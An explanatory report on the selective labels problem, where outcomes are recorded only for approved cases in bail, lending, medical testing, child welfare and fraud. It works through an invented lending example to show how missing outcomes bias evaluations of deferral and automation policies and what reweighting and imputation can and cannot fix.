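# Selective Labels and Feedback Loops in Deferral and Automation Policies

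## Why outcomes are missing for rejected cases

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict. Labels are selective when an organisation observes them only for cases that received a particular decision. The standard example is bail in the United States. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, the judge is supposed to base that decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The court can observe whether a released defendant appears, but a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the judge's prediction was right.

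*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examined 554,689 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. No such figure exists for the remaining 26.4%, about 146,000 cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that found over 60% of the US population lived in jurisdictions that use statistical risk tools for release decisions. Anyone who builds or checks such a tool works from records that lack these outcomes for defendants who were not released.

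Lending has the same structure, because a bank must make a loan to find out whether the applicant repays it. One German bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default, according to *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026). The other 5,780 applications have no repayment record.

In medicine, the decision that reveals the outcome is whether to test. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. About half had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. Published incidence statistics suggest a rate of about 2% for the whole group. Doctors tend to test the patients who worry them, so the tested group looks sicker than the population.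 The error is in the opposite direction in lending, because lenders approve the applicants who look safe.

### Notation

X denotes the features of a case that are recorded and available to a model, and U denotes unrecorded information that the human decision-maker used. D is the decision, with D = 1 when the case is let through (released, approved or tested) and D = 0 when it is not. Y is the outcome the case would have if let through, with Y = 1 for the event of interest, such as a default or a missed court date.

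Y is defined for every case, but the records contain it only where D = 1. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) writes the recorded outcome as 0 or 1 when D = 1 and as "not observed" otherwise, and notes that the problem is also called endogenous sample selection. The distinction between 0 and "not observed" matters in practice because a court database that stores a zero under "missed court dates" for a detained defendant records a missing value as a good outcome.

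U contains different information in different settings. A bail judge sees the defendant's demeanour and clothes. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the examples of a physician who has real-time test results that the model lacks, and a social worker who weighs what a caller said on the phone. They also point out that even an observed Y may be a poor proxy for what the decision-maker cares about, as when re-arrest is used to measure reoffending. This is a separate problem that filling in the missing outcomes does not fix.

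### A lending example

A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications and records one feature, the applicant's credit band. Of the applicants, 600 are in band A and 400 are in the riskier band B. Loan officers also interview each applicant but don't enter what they hear in the database. They approve 540 applicants in band A and 100 in band B.

| | Band A | Band B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
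| Approved | 540 | 100 | 640 |
| Defaults among the approved | 27 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 47 (7.3%) |
| Declined | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| Defaults if the officers had approved the declined | 6 (10%) | 120 (40%) | 126 (35%) |
| Defaults if the officers had approved everyone | 33 (5.5%) | 140 (35%) | 173 (17.3%) |

The last two rows are available only because the example is invented. A real lender would have only the first four, which give a default rate of 7.3%, while the rate among all applicants is 17.3%.

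### Missing by chance, through X, or through U

The harm from missing outcomes depends on how the decision-makers chose which cases to approve. If the lender had drawn its 640 approvals by lot, the approved applicants would default at the same 17.3% rate as everyone else, apart from sampling error, and the lender could estimate that rate from its own records. Statisticians would call the rejected applicants' outcomes missing completely at random, but lenders don't choose to approve applicants by lot.

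Now suppose the officers had looked at the band and nothing else, approving 540 and 100 applicants drawn by lot within each band. Band A would still be over-represented among the approved, so the overall rate on the books would be too low. But within a band the approved and the declined would default at the same rate, and the lender could repair the overall figure by giving each band its proper weight. The assumption behind that repair is ignorability: among cases with the same recorded features, being let through is unrelated to the outcome, or Y ⟂ D | X in symbols. (Confusingly, the statistical literature calls this "missing at random".)

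Within each band, the officers in the example used the interviews to turn away applicants who worried them. Ignorability fails because the declined applicants would have defaulted at twice the rate of the approved ones, 10% against 5% in band A and 40% against 20% in band B. A lender that assumed ignorability would apply 5% to all 600 applicants in band A and 20% to all 400 in band B, and would predict 110 defaults, or 11.0%. The mix of bands therefore accounts for the increase from 7.3% to 11.0%, and U accounts for the larger increase from 11.0% to 17.3%.

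The lender could not detect the second step from its records, which would look the same if the declined applicants had been no worse than the approved ones in their band. Another million applications handled in the same way would only let the lender estimate the 5% and the 20% more precisely.

U violates ignorability only if it is related to the outcome as well as the decision. If an officer declines more people when she is in a bad mood, her unrecorded mood affects D but is unrelated to who would repay, so ignorability still holds. Kleinberg and colleagues found signs that much of the variation in New York bail judges' decisions around their own usual pattern is noise of this kind. Whether that holds elsewhere is an empirical question, and the answer is hard to guess.

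Ignorability must be paired with overlap, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of being let through, P(D = 1 | X) > 0. The example satisfies overlap because officers approved 90% of band A and 25% of band B. If they had approved nobody in band B, that band would have no default rate to reweight, and any figure for it would have to be extrapolated from band A. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, because the cases that humans find easiest to reject never enter the labelled data. Laws create some of these gaps. For example, a defendant arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial.

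Ignorability and overlap are easy to confuse. *The price of a weak shadow variable* calls the German bank's missing outcomes non-ignorable by construction because the bank declined the applicants it judged most likely to default, but that reason is not quite enough. The bank decided with a scorecard built from 13 characteristics. If an analyst has all 13 and the bank followed the scorecard strictly, X explains every decision, however well the scorecard predicts default, so overlap fails, not ignorability. Ignorability fails if staff overrode the scorecard for reasons related to repayment, or if the analyst lacks some of the scorecard's inputs.

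### Why accuracy on approved cases does not settle who decides better

A model trained on let-through cases learns P(Y | X, D = 1), the risk among people with features X whom a human chose to let through. The decision requires P(Y | X), the risk among all people with those features. In the example, band B's risk is 20% among let-through cases and 35% among all cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues make this point about selective labels in general.

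The usual check, testing the model on cases held back from training, does not catch this error because the same officers screened those cases. A model that assigns 20% to band B would look perfectly calibrated on them. Accuracy is also misleading when measured only on approved applicants. The rule "everyone repays" is right for 593 of the 640 approved applicants, or 92.7%, but would be right for only 82.7% of all applicants.

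The problem is worse when a model is compared with the humans, which is the comparison that someone approving a model usually wants. Suppose a vendor proposes to drop the interviews, approve all of band A, and fill the remaining 40 places at random from band B. The number of loans stays at 640. Based on the default rates on the lender's books, the new policy should produce 30 defaults in band A and 8 in band B, a total of 38 against the officers' 47. In fact, band A would produce 33 and the 40 applicants from band B about 14, which also totals 47. The apparent saving of nine defaults comes from crediting the model with screening that the officers did in the interviews.

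The officers' record is incomplete too. Of the 360 people they declined, 234 would have repaid, and no report on the loan book includes them. A model that identified some of those 234 would be better than the officers in that respect, but the records could not be used to show it.

Kleinberg and colleagues describe the problem as one-sided. If a model would decline someone the officers approved, the records already contain the outcome, so the effect of the change is easy to count. The records contain no outcome for someone the officers declined, so the effect of approving that person can't be counted. Any model that changes who is approved while keeping the approval rate fixed makes both kinds of change. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system one hopes to improve.

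Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas for decades, and reviews such as Dawes, Faust and Meehl's in 1989 favoured the formulas. Kleinberg and colleagues object that this work largely ignored selective labels, for instance by looking only at people an employer had hired. The formulas may well have been better, but the comparisons support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to.

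### Where the idea came from

Several fields ran into the problem separately. In economics the classic case is wages, which a researcher observes only for people who work. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the resulting bias as the effect of leaving a variable out of the regression. If wages follow Xβ plus an error, the average wage among people who work is Xβ plus their average error, which is not zero when unrecorded influences on working also affect pay. Heckman's two-step remedy is to estimate each person's probability of working, then use it to construct the missing term and add that term to the wage regression. The standard version assumes that the unrecorded influences on working and on pay jointly follow a normal distribution. Balachandar and colleagues, whose model contains Heckman's as a special case, note that without further constraints,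 little besides such assumptions about functional form determines the estimates.

Medical statisticians encountered this problem when measuring the accuracy of diagnostic tests. Doctors send patients for the definitive reference test, which may be costly or invasive, mostly when they already look ill. Ransohoff and Feinstein called the resulting bias work-up bias in 1978; Begg and Greenes, who offered an early correction, called it verification bias in 1983. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values (the chance of disease given a positive or negative result) remain unbiased if referral depends only on that test's result, but not if doctors also act on other information about the patient. In this report's terms, the test result is part of X, and any other information that doctors used but nobody recorded is part of U.

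In credit scoring, reject inference refers to techniques that assign outcomes to rejected applicants so that the scoring model can learn from them, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes. Whether these techniques help is disputed. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that in the most relevant case, where missingness depends on the unseen outcome itself, they rely on expert judgement that nobody can test. For mortgages, *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) partly addressed the missing outcomes by checking whether rejected applicants had fallen behind on other loans 24 months after applying. This provides real information about rejected applicants, although missing a card payment is not the same as defaulting on a mortgage.

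The problem's current name dates from 2017, when *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues) described the bail version for a machine-learning audience and proposed contraction, a test that uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. The observation was older, even in criminal justice. Kleinberg and colleagues credit Bushway and Smith with a similar observation in 2007.

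### Deferral

So far a human has decided every case. A deferral policy is a rule that determines which cases a model decides and which go to a human, with G = 1 when the rule defers a case to the human. Research on "learning to defer", which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, studies how to train the model and this rule while taking the human's decisions into account. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows that in the simplest setting, where all errors are equally bad, the ideal rule is to defer when the human is at least as likely as the model to be right, given X. The human can be more accurate than even the best possible model built on X, because the human may know U.

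Estimating either chance requires Y, because Y determines who was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that existing methods for learning to defer do not carry over directly to selective labels, since nobody can score the human or the model on the unlabelled cases. For the invented lender, the unlabelled cases are the 360 declined applicants, 300 of whom are in band B, where the officers' interviews matter most.

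## What each decision route records, and how gaps distort the choice to automate

Under a deferral policy, either the model approves or declines a case, or the policy sends it to a human, who approves or declines it. The first step in evaluating such a policy is to list what the log contains for each of these four routes, which may be the real outcome, only a human's judgement, or only the model's score.

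In the table, approving a case means letting it through (D = 1). For a child-welfare hotline, that means sending an investigator, because the investigation reveals the outcome.

| | Model approves | Model declines | Human approves | Human declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Outcome, late: repayment or default | Nothing | Outcome, late: repayment or default | Judgement only |
| Pretrial release | Outcome: missed court dates, re-arrests | Nothing | Outcome: missed court dates, re-arrests | Judgement only |
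| Child-welfare hotline (approve = investigate) | Outcome, late: removal from home | Nothing, unless someone calls again | Outcome, late: removal from home | Judgement only, unless someone calls again |
| Content moderation (approve = leave up) | Nothing | Nothing | Judgement only | Judgement only |
| Fraud alerts (approve = let the payment go ahead) | Outcome, late, if the cardholder disputes the payment | Nothing | Judgement, then an outcome if the cardholder disputes the payment | Judgement only |

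Liu and colleagues describe risk tools that advise judges rather than replace them, so the first two pretrial cells show what a court would learn if it automated the decision. A re-arrest is also a less reliable record than a missed court date, because it depends on where police patrol as well as on what a person did. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, simulated a population in which neighbourhood affected arrests but had little effect on behaviour. Compared with a model that left neighbourhood out, a model that included it predicted arrests better but offending worse.

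The nearest thing to an automated route in child welfare is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff have used a risk model since 2016. It scores each report of suspected abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. According to the county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), a score of 18 or more sets the default to "investigate" if a child under 16 lives in the home, and a score of 12 or less sets it to "do not investigate" if every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. The county has widened the low-risk default since 2019, although it learns least about the reports it does not investigate. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives the earlier cut-off as below 11 and the minimum age as 12, which covered 4% of referrals.

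Vaithianathan and colleagues had 82,211 records of a child named in a referral, and built their model on the 45,801 that led to an investigation. An earlier version also used the rest, with a different outcome for each route. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), that version predicted removal from home within two years if the county investigated, and a new referral within two years if it did not. Staff saw the highest score. But repeated calls can come from a custody dispute, so a new referral does not measure the same thing as a removal, and the county dropped the second outcome.

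Hospital records were a better check because hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family. Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the referrals to records from the local children's hospital and found that the odds of an injury visit were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals. They used cancer as a placebo outcome, since abuse does not cause it, and found no strong association with high-risk referrals overall. Among non-black children, however, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68 (95% interval 1.16 to 2.43), which weakens the claim that the score identifies only abuse-related harm.

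*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a system that approves payments with low fraud scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to analysts. The approval error is the share of approved payments that are fraudulent, and the blocking error is the share of blocked payments that are legitimate. Disputes eventually reveal much of the approval error but nothing about the blocking error, because a blocked payment produces no charge to dispute.

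Dispute records can also be wrong. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their statements, so an undisputed payment may still be fraudulent. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) notes that customers also reverse charges for goods that disappointed them, so a bank that treats every reversal as fraud mislabels these genuine payments.

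Content moderation fits the pattern least well. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists it among the fields with selective labels, alongside medical testing, hiring and financial auditing. But no later event reveals whether a post was hateful, and Guerdan and colleagues hold that in tasks that rely on annotators' ratings, the decision does not affect the target. If the platform keeps a copy of the post, it can ask another moderator to rate it, whatever the first decision was. A court has no comparable way to find out what a detained defendant would have done if released. The second rating is still a judgement, and Guerdan and colleagues note that ratings vary with the rater, the context and the instructions.

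The log can also lack the answer of whichever party, human or model, did not decide the case. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, separate two situations. A platform can usually run its model on every post, so it has both the model's answer and the human's for the posts it deferred. A hospital that sends some patients to a model and the rest to doctors has no doctor's diagnosis for the first group. If the system's owner also withholds the model's predictions for deferred cases, perhaps during an outside audit, no case has both answers.

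### Human judgements used as labels

When a log holds only human judgements, there is often no alternative to training on them in place of outcomes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of radiology tools that learn to predict radiologists' diagnoses and hate-speech detectors that learn to predict annotators' ratings. Such a model estimates what a human would decide given X. If it scores well on new cases, it agrees with the humans, who may be wrong.

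For the invented lender, the rule "approve band A, decline band B" matches the officers' decisions on 840 of the 1,000 applications, or 84%. It makes the right decision on only 707: the 567 in band A from applicants who would repay and the 140 in band B from applicants who would default. The officers' own decisions have 100% agreement by definition, but they are right on 719.

Some lenders might go further and record each refused application as a default. The hypothetical lender would then count 407 defaults among 1,000 applicants, or 40.7%, when the true default rate is 17.3%. In band A, the rate would rise from 5.5% to 14.5%.

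Treating the human's decision as the correct label is a circular mistake in a deferral policy, because the human is then right on every case by definition and the model can at best tie. A rule that defers whenever the human is at least as likely as the model to be right would defer every case. Guerdan and colleagues list five methods for combining humans and models, including one by Madras and colleagues, that assume the recorded label is the target. That assumption is more plausible when the label is an event, such as a default, than when it is somebody's opinion.

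Agreement with the model also rises when humans can see its score. Allegheny County DHS cites research that found screeners' decisions moved closer to the model's predicted risk after the county introduced the tool. An agreement rate from that period therefore partly measures the model's influence on the screeners. The county withholds the score from the investigators who visit the family, so the score can't directly shape the later outcome.

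Learning from human decisions can still be reasonable for some cases. Overlap fails when experts always decline a certain kind of case. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore use the experts' decision as the label where many experts appear to agree, and the observed outcome elsewhere. This assumes that consistent experts are correct. As they acknowledge, experts can also be consistent because they share a bias, and the data alone are not enough to distinguish shared bias from correct judgment.

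In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the same kind of hotline. They trained one model to predict the screeners' decisions and another, on investigated calls, to predict removal from home. They then compared the two on calls that screeners confidently turned away, where a disagreement would have meant that one model was wrong. In the real data, the second model also gave these calls a fairly low risk. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody investigated those calls, so both models could be wrong.

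### Outcomes that arrive late

The cells marked "outcome" are empty at first. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one working fraud system, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Customers typically ask to reverse a charge nearly a month after the payment. The Allegheny model needs two years of follow-up. Its second version, which replaced the first after November 2018, was trained on referrals made between April 2010 and July 2014.

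Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. The simplest error during this period is to count every unfinished case as a success. If the lender did this for band B when only 10 of the eventual 20 defaults had happened, it would calculate a default rate of 10% among its approved loans instead of the eventual 20%.

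The first labels to arrive also come from an unusual set of cases. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day. Investigators label the flagged payments quickly, while labels for the others come later. The system trains separate classifiers on the early and late labels and combines their scores.

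A lender can avoid the first error by using only loans old enough to have run their course, but those loans went to past applicants, who may differ from current ones. Deng proves that no procedure using only past observations can guarantee a limit on current risk without an assumption about how far the present can differ from the past. If a fraud team is about to approve a set of payments automatically, everything it has observed so far is consistent with none of them being fraudulent or with all of them being fraudulent, because their labels have not arrived.

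Deng's own restriction is an allowance for change that grows with the age of the evidence. If the organisation allows for one percentage point of change a month and its evidence is six months old on average, it must add six points to its estimated risk. It has to choose the monthly rate before it looks at the errors. If the rate is too low, the guaranteed risk is too low by the shortfall multiplied by the average age of the evidence.

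Monitoring the inputs does not remove the need for that choice. Solozobov took about 590,000 card transactions, introduced artificial changes and hid the labels for 30 to 180 days. The monitoring system caught every change that altered the mix of transactions, but none that altered only the link between features and fraud. The experiment was artificial, but this failure follows from the set-up, because a monitor that uses only the features cannot detect a change that leaves them alone, and fraudsters have good reason to make that kind of change.

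### The value of automating a group

Whether these gaps matter depends on the choice they feed into. For the lender, the choice is whether to approve a whole band automatically or to keep sending it to the officers. Let b be the gain from a repaid loan, c the loss from a default and r the cost of one review. For a group of n applicants:

Value of automatic approval = n × [b(1 − p) − cp]

Value of review = n × {a[b(1 − q) − cq] − r}

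Here p is the default rate if the lender approves everyone in the group, a is the share the officers approve, and q is the default rate among those they approve. A declined application earns nothing. The rate p is an average of q and the default rate s that the declined applicants would have had:

p = aq + (1 − a)s

The lender sets b = 1, c = 3 and r = 0.02, and treats all loans as the same size.

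| Term | Band A | Band B | Do the records supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n, applicants | 600 | 400 | Yes |
| a, share approved by officers | 90% | 25% | Yes |
| q, default rate among the approved | 5% | 20% | Yes, once the loans have matured |
| s, default rate among the declined | 10% | 40% | **No** |
| p, default rate among all | 5.5% | 35% | **No**, because it contains s |

A lender that overlooks the gap will use q in place of p and value automatic approval in band B at 400 × (0.80 − 3 × 0.20) = +80. Review earns 80 from the repaid loans, loses 60 on the defaults and costs 8, which leaves +12, so automation appears much better. At the true default rate of 35%, automatic approval is worth 400 × (0.65 − 3 × 0.35) = −160.

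| Value to the lender | Band A | Band B |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval, at the approved loans' default rate | 480 | 80 |
| Automatic approval, at the true default rate | 468 | −160 |
| Review by officers | 420 | 12 |

In band A automation wins on either figure. The lender would overstate its value by 12 but would still make the right choice.

Subtracting the value of review from the value of automation shows why the bands differ. Both policies approve the applicants whom the officers would have approved, so those loans cancel. What remains is the value of lending to the declined applicants, plus the saved review costs:

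Difference = n(1 − a) × [b(1 − s) − cs] + nr

For band A this is 36 + 12 = 48, and for band B it is −180 + 8 = −172. The large, well-documented part of the loan book drops out of the comparison, which depends on the one rate missing from the records.

The lender can still set the difference to zero and solve for the value of s at which the decision would change. This break-even rate is 30% in band A and about 25.7% in band B. In band A, review is the better choice only if declined applicants default at more than six times the rate of approved ones. In band B, the break-even rate is not far above the 20% default rate among approved loans, so officers need only a modest ability to spot bad risks for review to be better. A missing outcome matters to the decision when a plausible value for it would reverse the choice, so the lender should focus its effort on band B.

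The opposite error can also reverse a choice. If the lender entered refusals as defaults, band A's default rate would appear to be 14.5%, and automatic approval would appear to be worth only 252. The lender would then keep paying officers to review a band it should automate.

The calculation makes some simplifications that don't hold in other settings. Deng reports errors by transaction value as well as by count, because a few very large losses can occur even when the fraud rate is low. A more serious simplification is the assumption that a refusal earns the lender zero, which is the only reason the lender's value of review is complete. When a hotline worker turns away a call about a child who is later harmed, that harm belongs in the value of human review, but the records may never link it to the decision. Both sides of the comparison are therefore missing terms for the hotline.

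Automation also changes which data are missing. If the lender approves all of band A automatically, it will eventually observe all 33 defaults and know p. But the officers will no longer interview those applicants, so the lender will have no current figures for a and q. The value of 420 for review will be a historical estimate that becomes less reliable as the applicants change.

### Which quantity to estimate

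An evaluator must decide which quantity to estimate before choosing a method, because different quantities need different missing outcomes.

The value of a whole policy is the total over every group, whether the model or a reviewer decides. Automating band A and reviewing band B is worth 468 + 12 = 480, automating both bands is worth 308, and reviewing both is worth 432. If we use the approved loans' default rates instead, the same three policies appear to be worth 492, 560 and 432, so automating both bands looks best when it is actually the worst of the three. A board needs the total to know whether a lending programme will cover its costs, so it needs p for every group that the model would approve.

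Someone choosing between two policies needs to know only the difference in their results. Moving from full review to automation in band A alone gains 48, and the evaluator can estimate that gain without knowing anything about the 300 declined applicants in band B, since both policies treat them alike. However, the alternative policy must be realistic. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without the model, which may be to apply a simple eligibility rule rather than judge each case. A model can outperform unaided officers and still be no better than such a rule.

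The effect of moving the deferral cut-off is narrower. Palomba and colleagues consider systems that score each case by how much it needs a human and defer it when the score passes a cut-off. They define the effect as the expected difference in accuracy between the human and the model for cases exactly at the cut-off. Their framework assumes that the correct label of every test case is known, but the lender would not have labels for applicants whom either party declined. Even with complete labels, the effect applies only near the cut-off. It could support sending slightly fewer cases to the officers, but the lender could not use it to predict what would happen if it stopped reviewing band B.

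## Reweighting and imputation when recorded features explain the decision

If ignorability and overlap hold, an evaluator can use the approved cases to estimate how the declined cases would have turned out if approved. The evaluator can give more weight to approved cases that resemble many declined ones, predict the missing outcomes with a model, or combine the two. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) traces these standard methods to research on missing data, most of it from the 1990s.

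### Three estimators

Inverse-probability weighting starts from the approval probability e(X) = P(D = 1 | X), which statisticians call the propensity score. Each approved case counts 1/e(X) times:

Estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ DᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ)

The sum covers all n cases, but declined cases add nothing because their D is 0. The invented lender's officers approved 90% of band A, so each approved applicant there stands for 1.11 applicants, and the 27 defaults become 27/0.9 = 30. They approved 25% of band B, so each approved applicant there stands for four, and the 20 defaults become 20/0.25 = 80. The estimate is 110 defaults, or 11.0% of the 1,000 applicants.

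Dividing by e(X) restores each band to its full size. The band's estimated default rate is right only if the declined applicants would have defaulted as often as the approved ones. This is the ignorability assumption.

Outcome regression, also called imputation, uses a model m(X) of the default rate among approved cases. The evaluator applies the model to everyone and averages the predictions:

Estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ m(Xᵢ)

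For the lender, m(X) is 5% in band A and 20% in band B, which gives 30 + 80 = 110 defaults again. The two methods agree exactly because the single feature has only two values, so neither e(X) nor m(X) has to be modeled. With hundreds of features, the evaluator has to fit a statistical model for each, and either model could be wrong.

The doubly robust estimator uses both models:

Estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ { m(Xᵢ) + Dᵢ[Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)] / e(Xᵢ) }

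The first term is the outcome model's prediction. The second term takes the model's errors on approved cases, where the records contain the outcome, and reweights them to represent the whole population.

Suppose the lender's outcome model is poor and predicts a 10% chance of default for every applicant, or 100 defaults in total. Among the approved applicants in band A it predicts 54 defaults, but only 27 occurred. Among those in band B it predicts 10, but 20 occurred. Dividing each band's error by its approval rate gives −27/0.9 = −30 and +10/0.25 = +40, so the corrected total is 100 − 30 + 40 = 110.

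Now suppose the outcome model is right but the approval model is wrong and gives everyone a 64% chance of approval. The outcome model's errors add up to zero within each band, and they still do after we divide them by the wrong probability, so the estimate stays correct.

| Estimated defaults | Outcome regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 110 | 110 | 110 |
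| Outcome model wrong | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Approval model wrong | 110 | 73 | 110 |
| Both models wrong | 100 | 73 | 73 |

If m̂ and ê are the fitted models, the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average of [m(X) − m̂(X)] × [e(X) − ê(X)] / ê(X). Because the two errors are multiplied, the bias is zero if either error is zero and small if both are small.

Even the best entry in the table is 63 defaults short of the true 173. Doubly robust estimation protects against some mistakes in modelling X, but not against unrecorded information, because even a perfect m(X) describes only the people the officers approved.

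The correction also doesn't change the lender's decision about automation. Weighting multiplies both the loans and the defaults in band B by four, so the estimated default rate there stays at 20%. Automatic approval of band B still appears to be worth +80 when it is really worth −160. Because the overall estimate rises from 7.3% to 11.0%, a lender might wrongly think it had fixed the problem.

The evaluator can apply the same weights when measuring a model's performance. One such measure is recall, the share of defaults that a model flags. Among approved loans, a rule that flags everyone in band B flags 20 of 47 defaults, for a recall of 43%. With weights, the estimate is 80 of 110, or 73%. The true recall is 140 of 173, or 81%.

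In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that any algorithm could achieve. For arbitrary measures of error, they obtain a single answer only by making the same assumptions, ignorability and an approval probability that stays above a fixed minimum. Their draft does not yet apply the method to real data.

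### When overlap fails

When approval depends strictly on a cut-off on a score that the analyst has, as with the German bank's scorecard without overrides, ignorability holds but overlap fails. Applicants below the cut-off have no chance of approval, so the weight 1/e(X) is undefined. Outcome regression still produces a default rate for them, but the lender has no loans on which to check it. Methods that relax ignorability may still need overlap. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) lets hidden outcomes differ from observed ones among cases with the same features, but still assumes that every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

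Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, discuss learning from the logs of automated systems, such as those that place advertisements. If the old system always made the same choice for the same input, a policy learned from its logs can be poor however long the logs are.

A cut-off can also make a new model look better than an equally good old one. Fertility clinics learn whether an embryo leads to a pregnancy only if they transfer it. *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* simulated two models that each had an AUROC of 0.76. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) On the embryos selected using the first model, that model's AUROC was 0.59 and the second model's was 0.74. The gap was smaller when the models' scores were more alike. Weighting could not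 correct the comparison, because the selected group included no embryos below the first model's threshold.

Very small approval probabilities also make the estimate unstable. If the lender's officers had approved only four applicants in band B, each would have represented 100 people, and one extra default would have raised the overall estimate by ten percentage points. Swaminathan and Joachims show that the variance of the weighted estimate has no upper limit as these probabilities approach zero. A common remedy is to cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. With the lender's actual numbers, a cap of 2 would cut band B's contribution from 80 defaults to 40.

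Another remedy is to estimate a different quantity. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, explain that the usual quantities may be impossible to identify when overlap fails, and they give guidance on choosing another. A lender could report a default rate only for the kinds of applicant it sometimes approves. That is honest, but it may leave out the people the lender has to decide about. For example, a lender considering automated approvals just below its old cut-off needs an estimate for the group that has no repayment records.

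Ignorability and overlap are also hard to satisfy together. If the lender's officers entered their interview notes in the database, U would shrink and ignorability would become more plausible. But the notes would also let an analyst predict the officers' decisions better, so more approval probabilities would be close to zero or one. The method works best when the remaining variation in decisions comes from something unrelated to repayment, such as an officer's mood.

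The two problems occur together in intensive care. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient who seems unlikely to recover, and then nobody learns whether the patient could have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) notes that overlap fails for any type of patient whose life support doctors always withdraw. The study compared ten versions of a recovery model, some of which used inverse-probability weights or treated experts' opinions as labels. Their average scores ranged only from 0.921 to 0.927, which gives a hospital little basis for choosing between them. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) adds that the decision to withdraw may depend on bedside factors that nobody recorded, so ignorability is also doubtful.

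### What the available checks can detect

An evaluator should look at the weights before looking at the estimate. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) proposes abandoning weighting if any of three conditions holds:

- After weighting, the average of a feature differs from its target by more than 0.10 standard deviations.
- The largest weight is more than 100 times the median weight.
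- The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is below half the actual sample size.

These thresholds are the paper's own rules of thumb. In its retail example, the chance of selection was 90% for some customers and 1% for others. The largest weight was 681,289 times the median, and the features remained 2.197 standard deviations apart after weighting. Yet the effective sample size was 93.5% of the sample, so an analyst who checked only that number would have seen no problem. Even weights that used the true structure of the selection process left an error of about six percentage points.

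The invented lender's weights pass all three tests. They reproduce the 600 and 400 applicants exactly, the largest weight is 3.6 times the median, and the effective sample size is 441 of 640 loans, or 69%. The estimate is still 63 defaults too low. Checks on weights use only X and D, so they can reveal poor overlap but cannot detect a link between U and the outcome.

In a simulation in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), the chance that a patient was tested depended on a hidden factor, U. A model trained on the tested patients ranked patients in the wrong order, and weights calculated from the recorded feature, X, made no difference to its performance. Weights that used U raised the AUROC to 0.638, but a real hospital would not have those weights.

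Comparing decision-makers can reveal some uses of unrecorded information. If applicants reach the loan officers at random and the officers consider only the band, approved loans in band B should default equally often whichever officer approved them. If a strict officer's band B loans default less often than a lenient officer's, the officers are probably screening on something else. But if all the officers approve the same share and interpret the interviews in the same way, their default rates will match, and the comparison won't reveal that they are using the interviews.

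An organisation can check the estimate directly by accepting a random sample of the people it would normally decline. If the lender had approved 50 such applicants in band B, it would expect 10 defaults under ignorability, but the true rate would produce about 20. The sample tests the estimate only for the period and groups it covers, so it might miss errors in a small group or among later applicants.

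### Medical and child-welfare models

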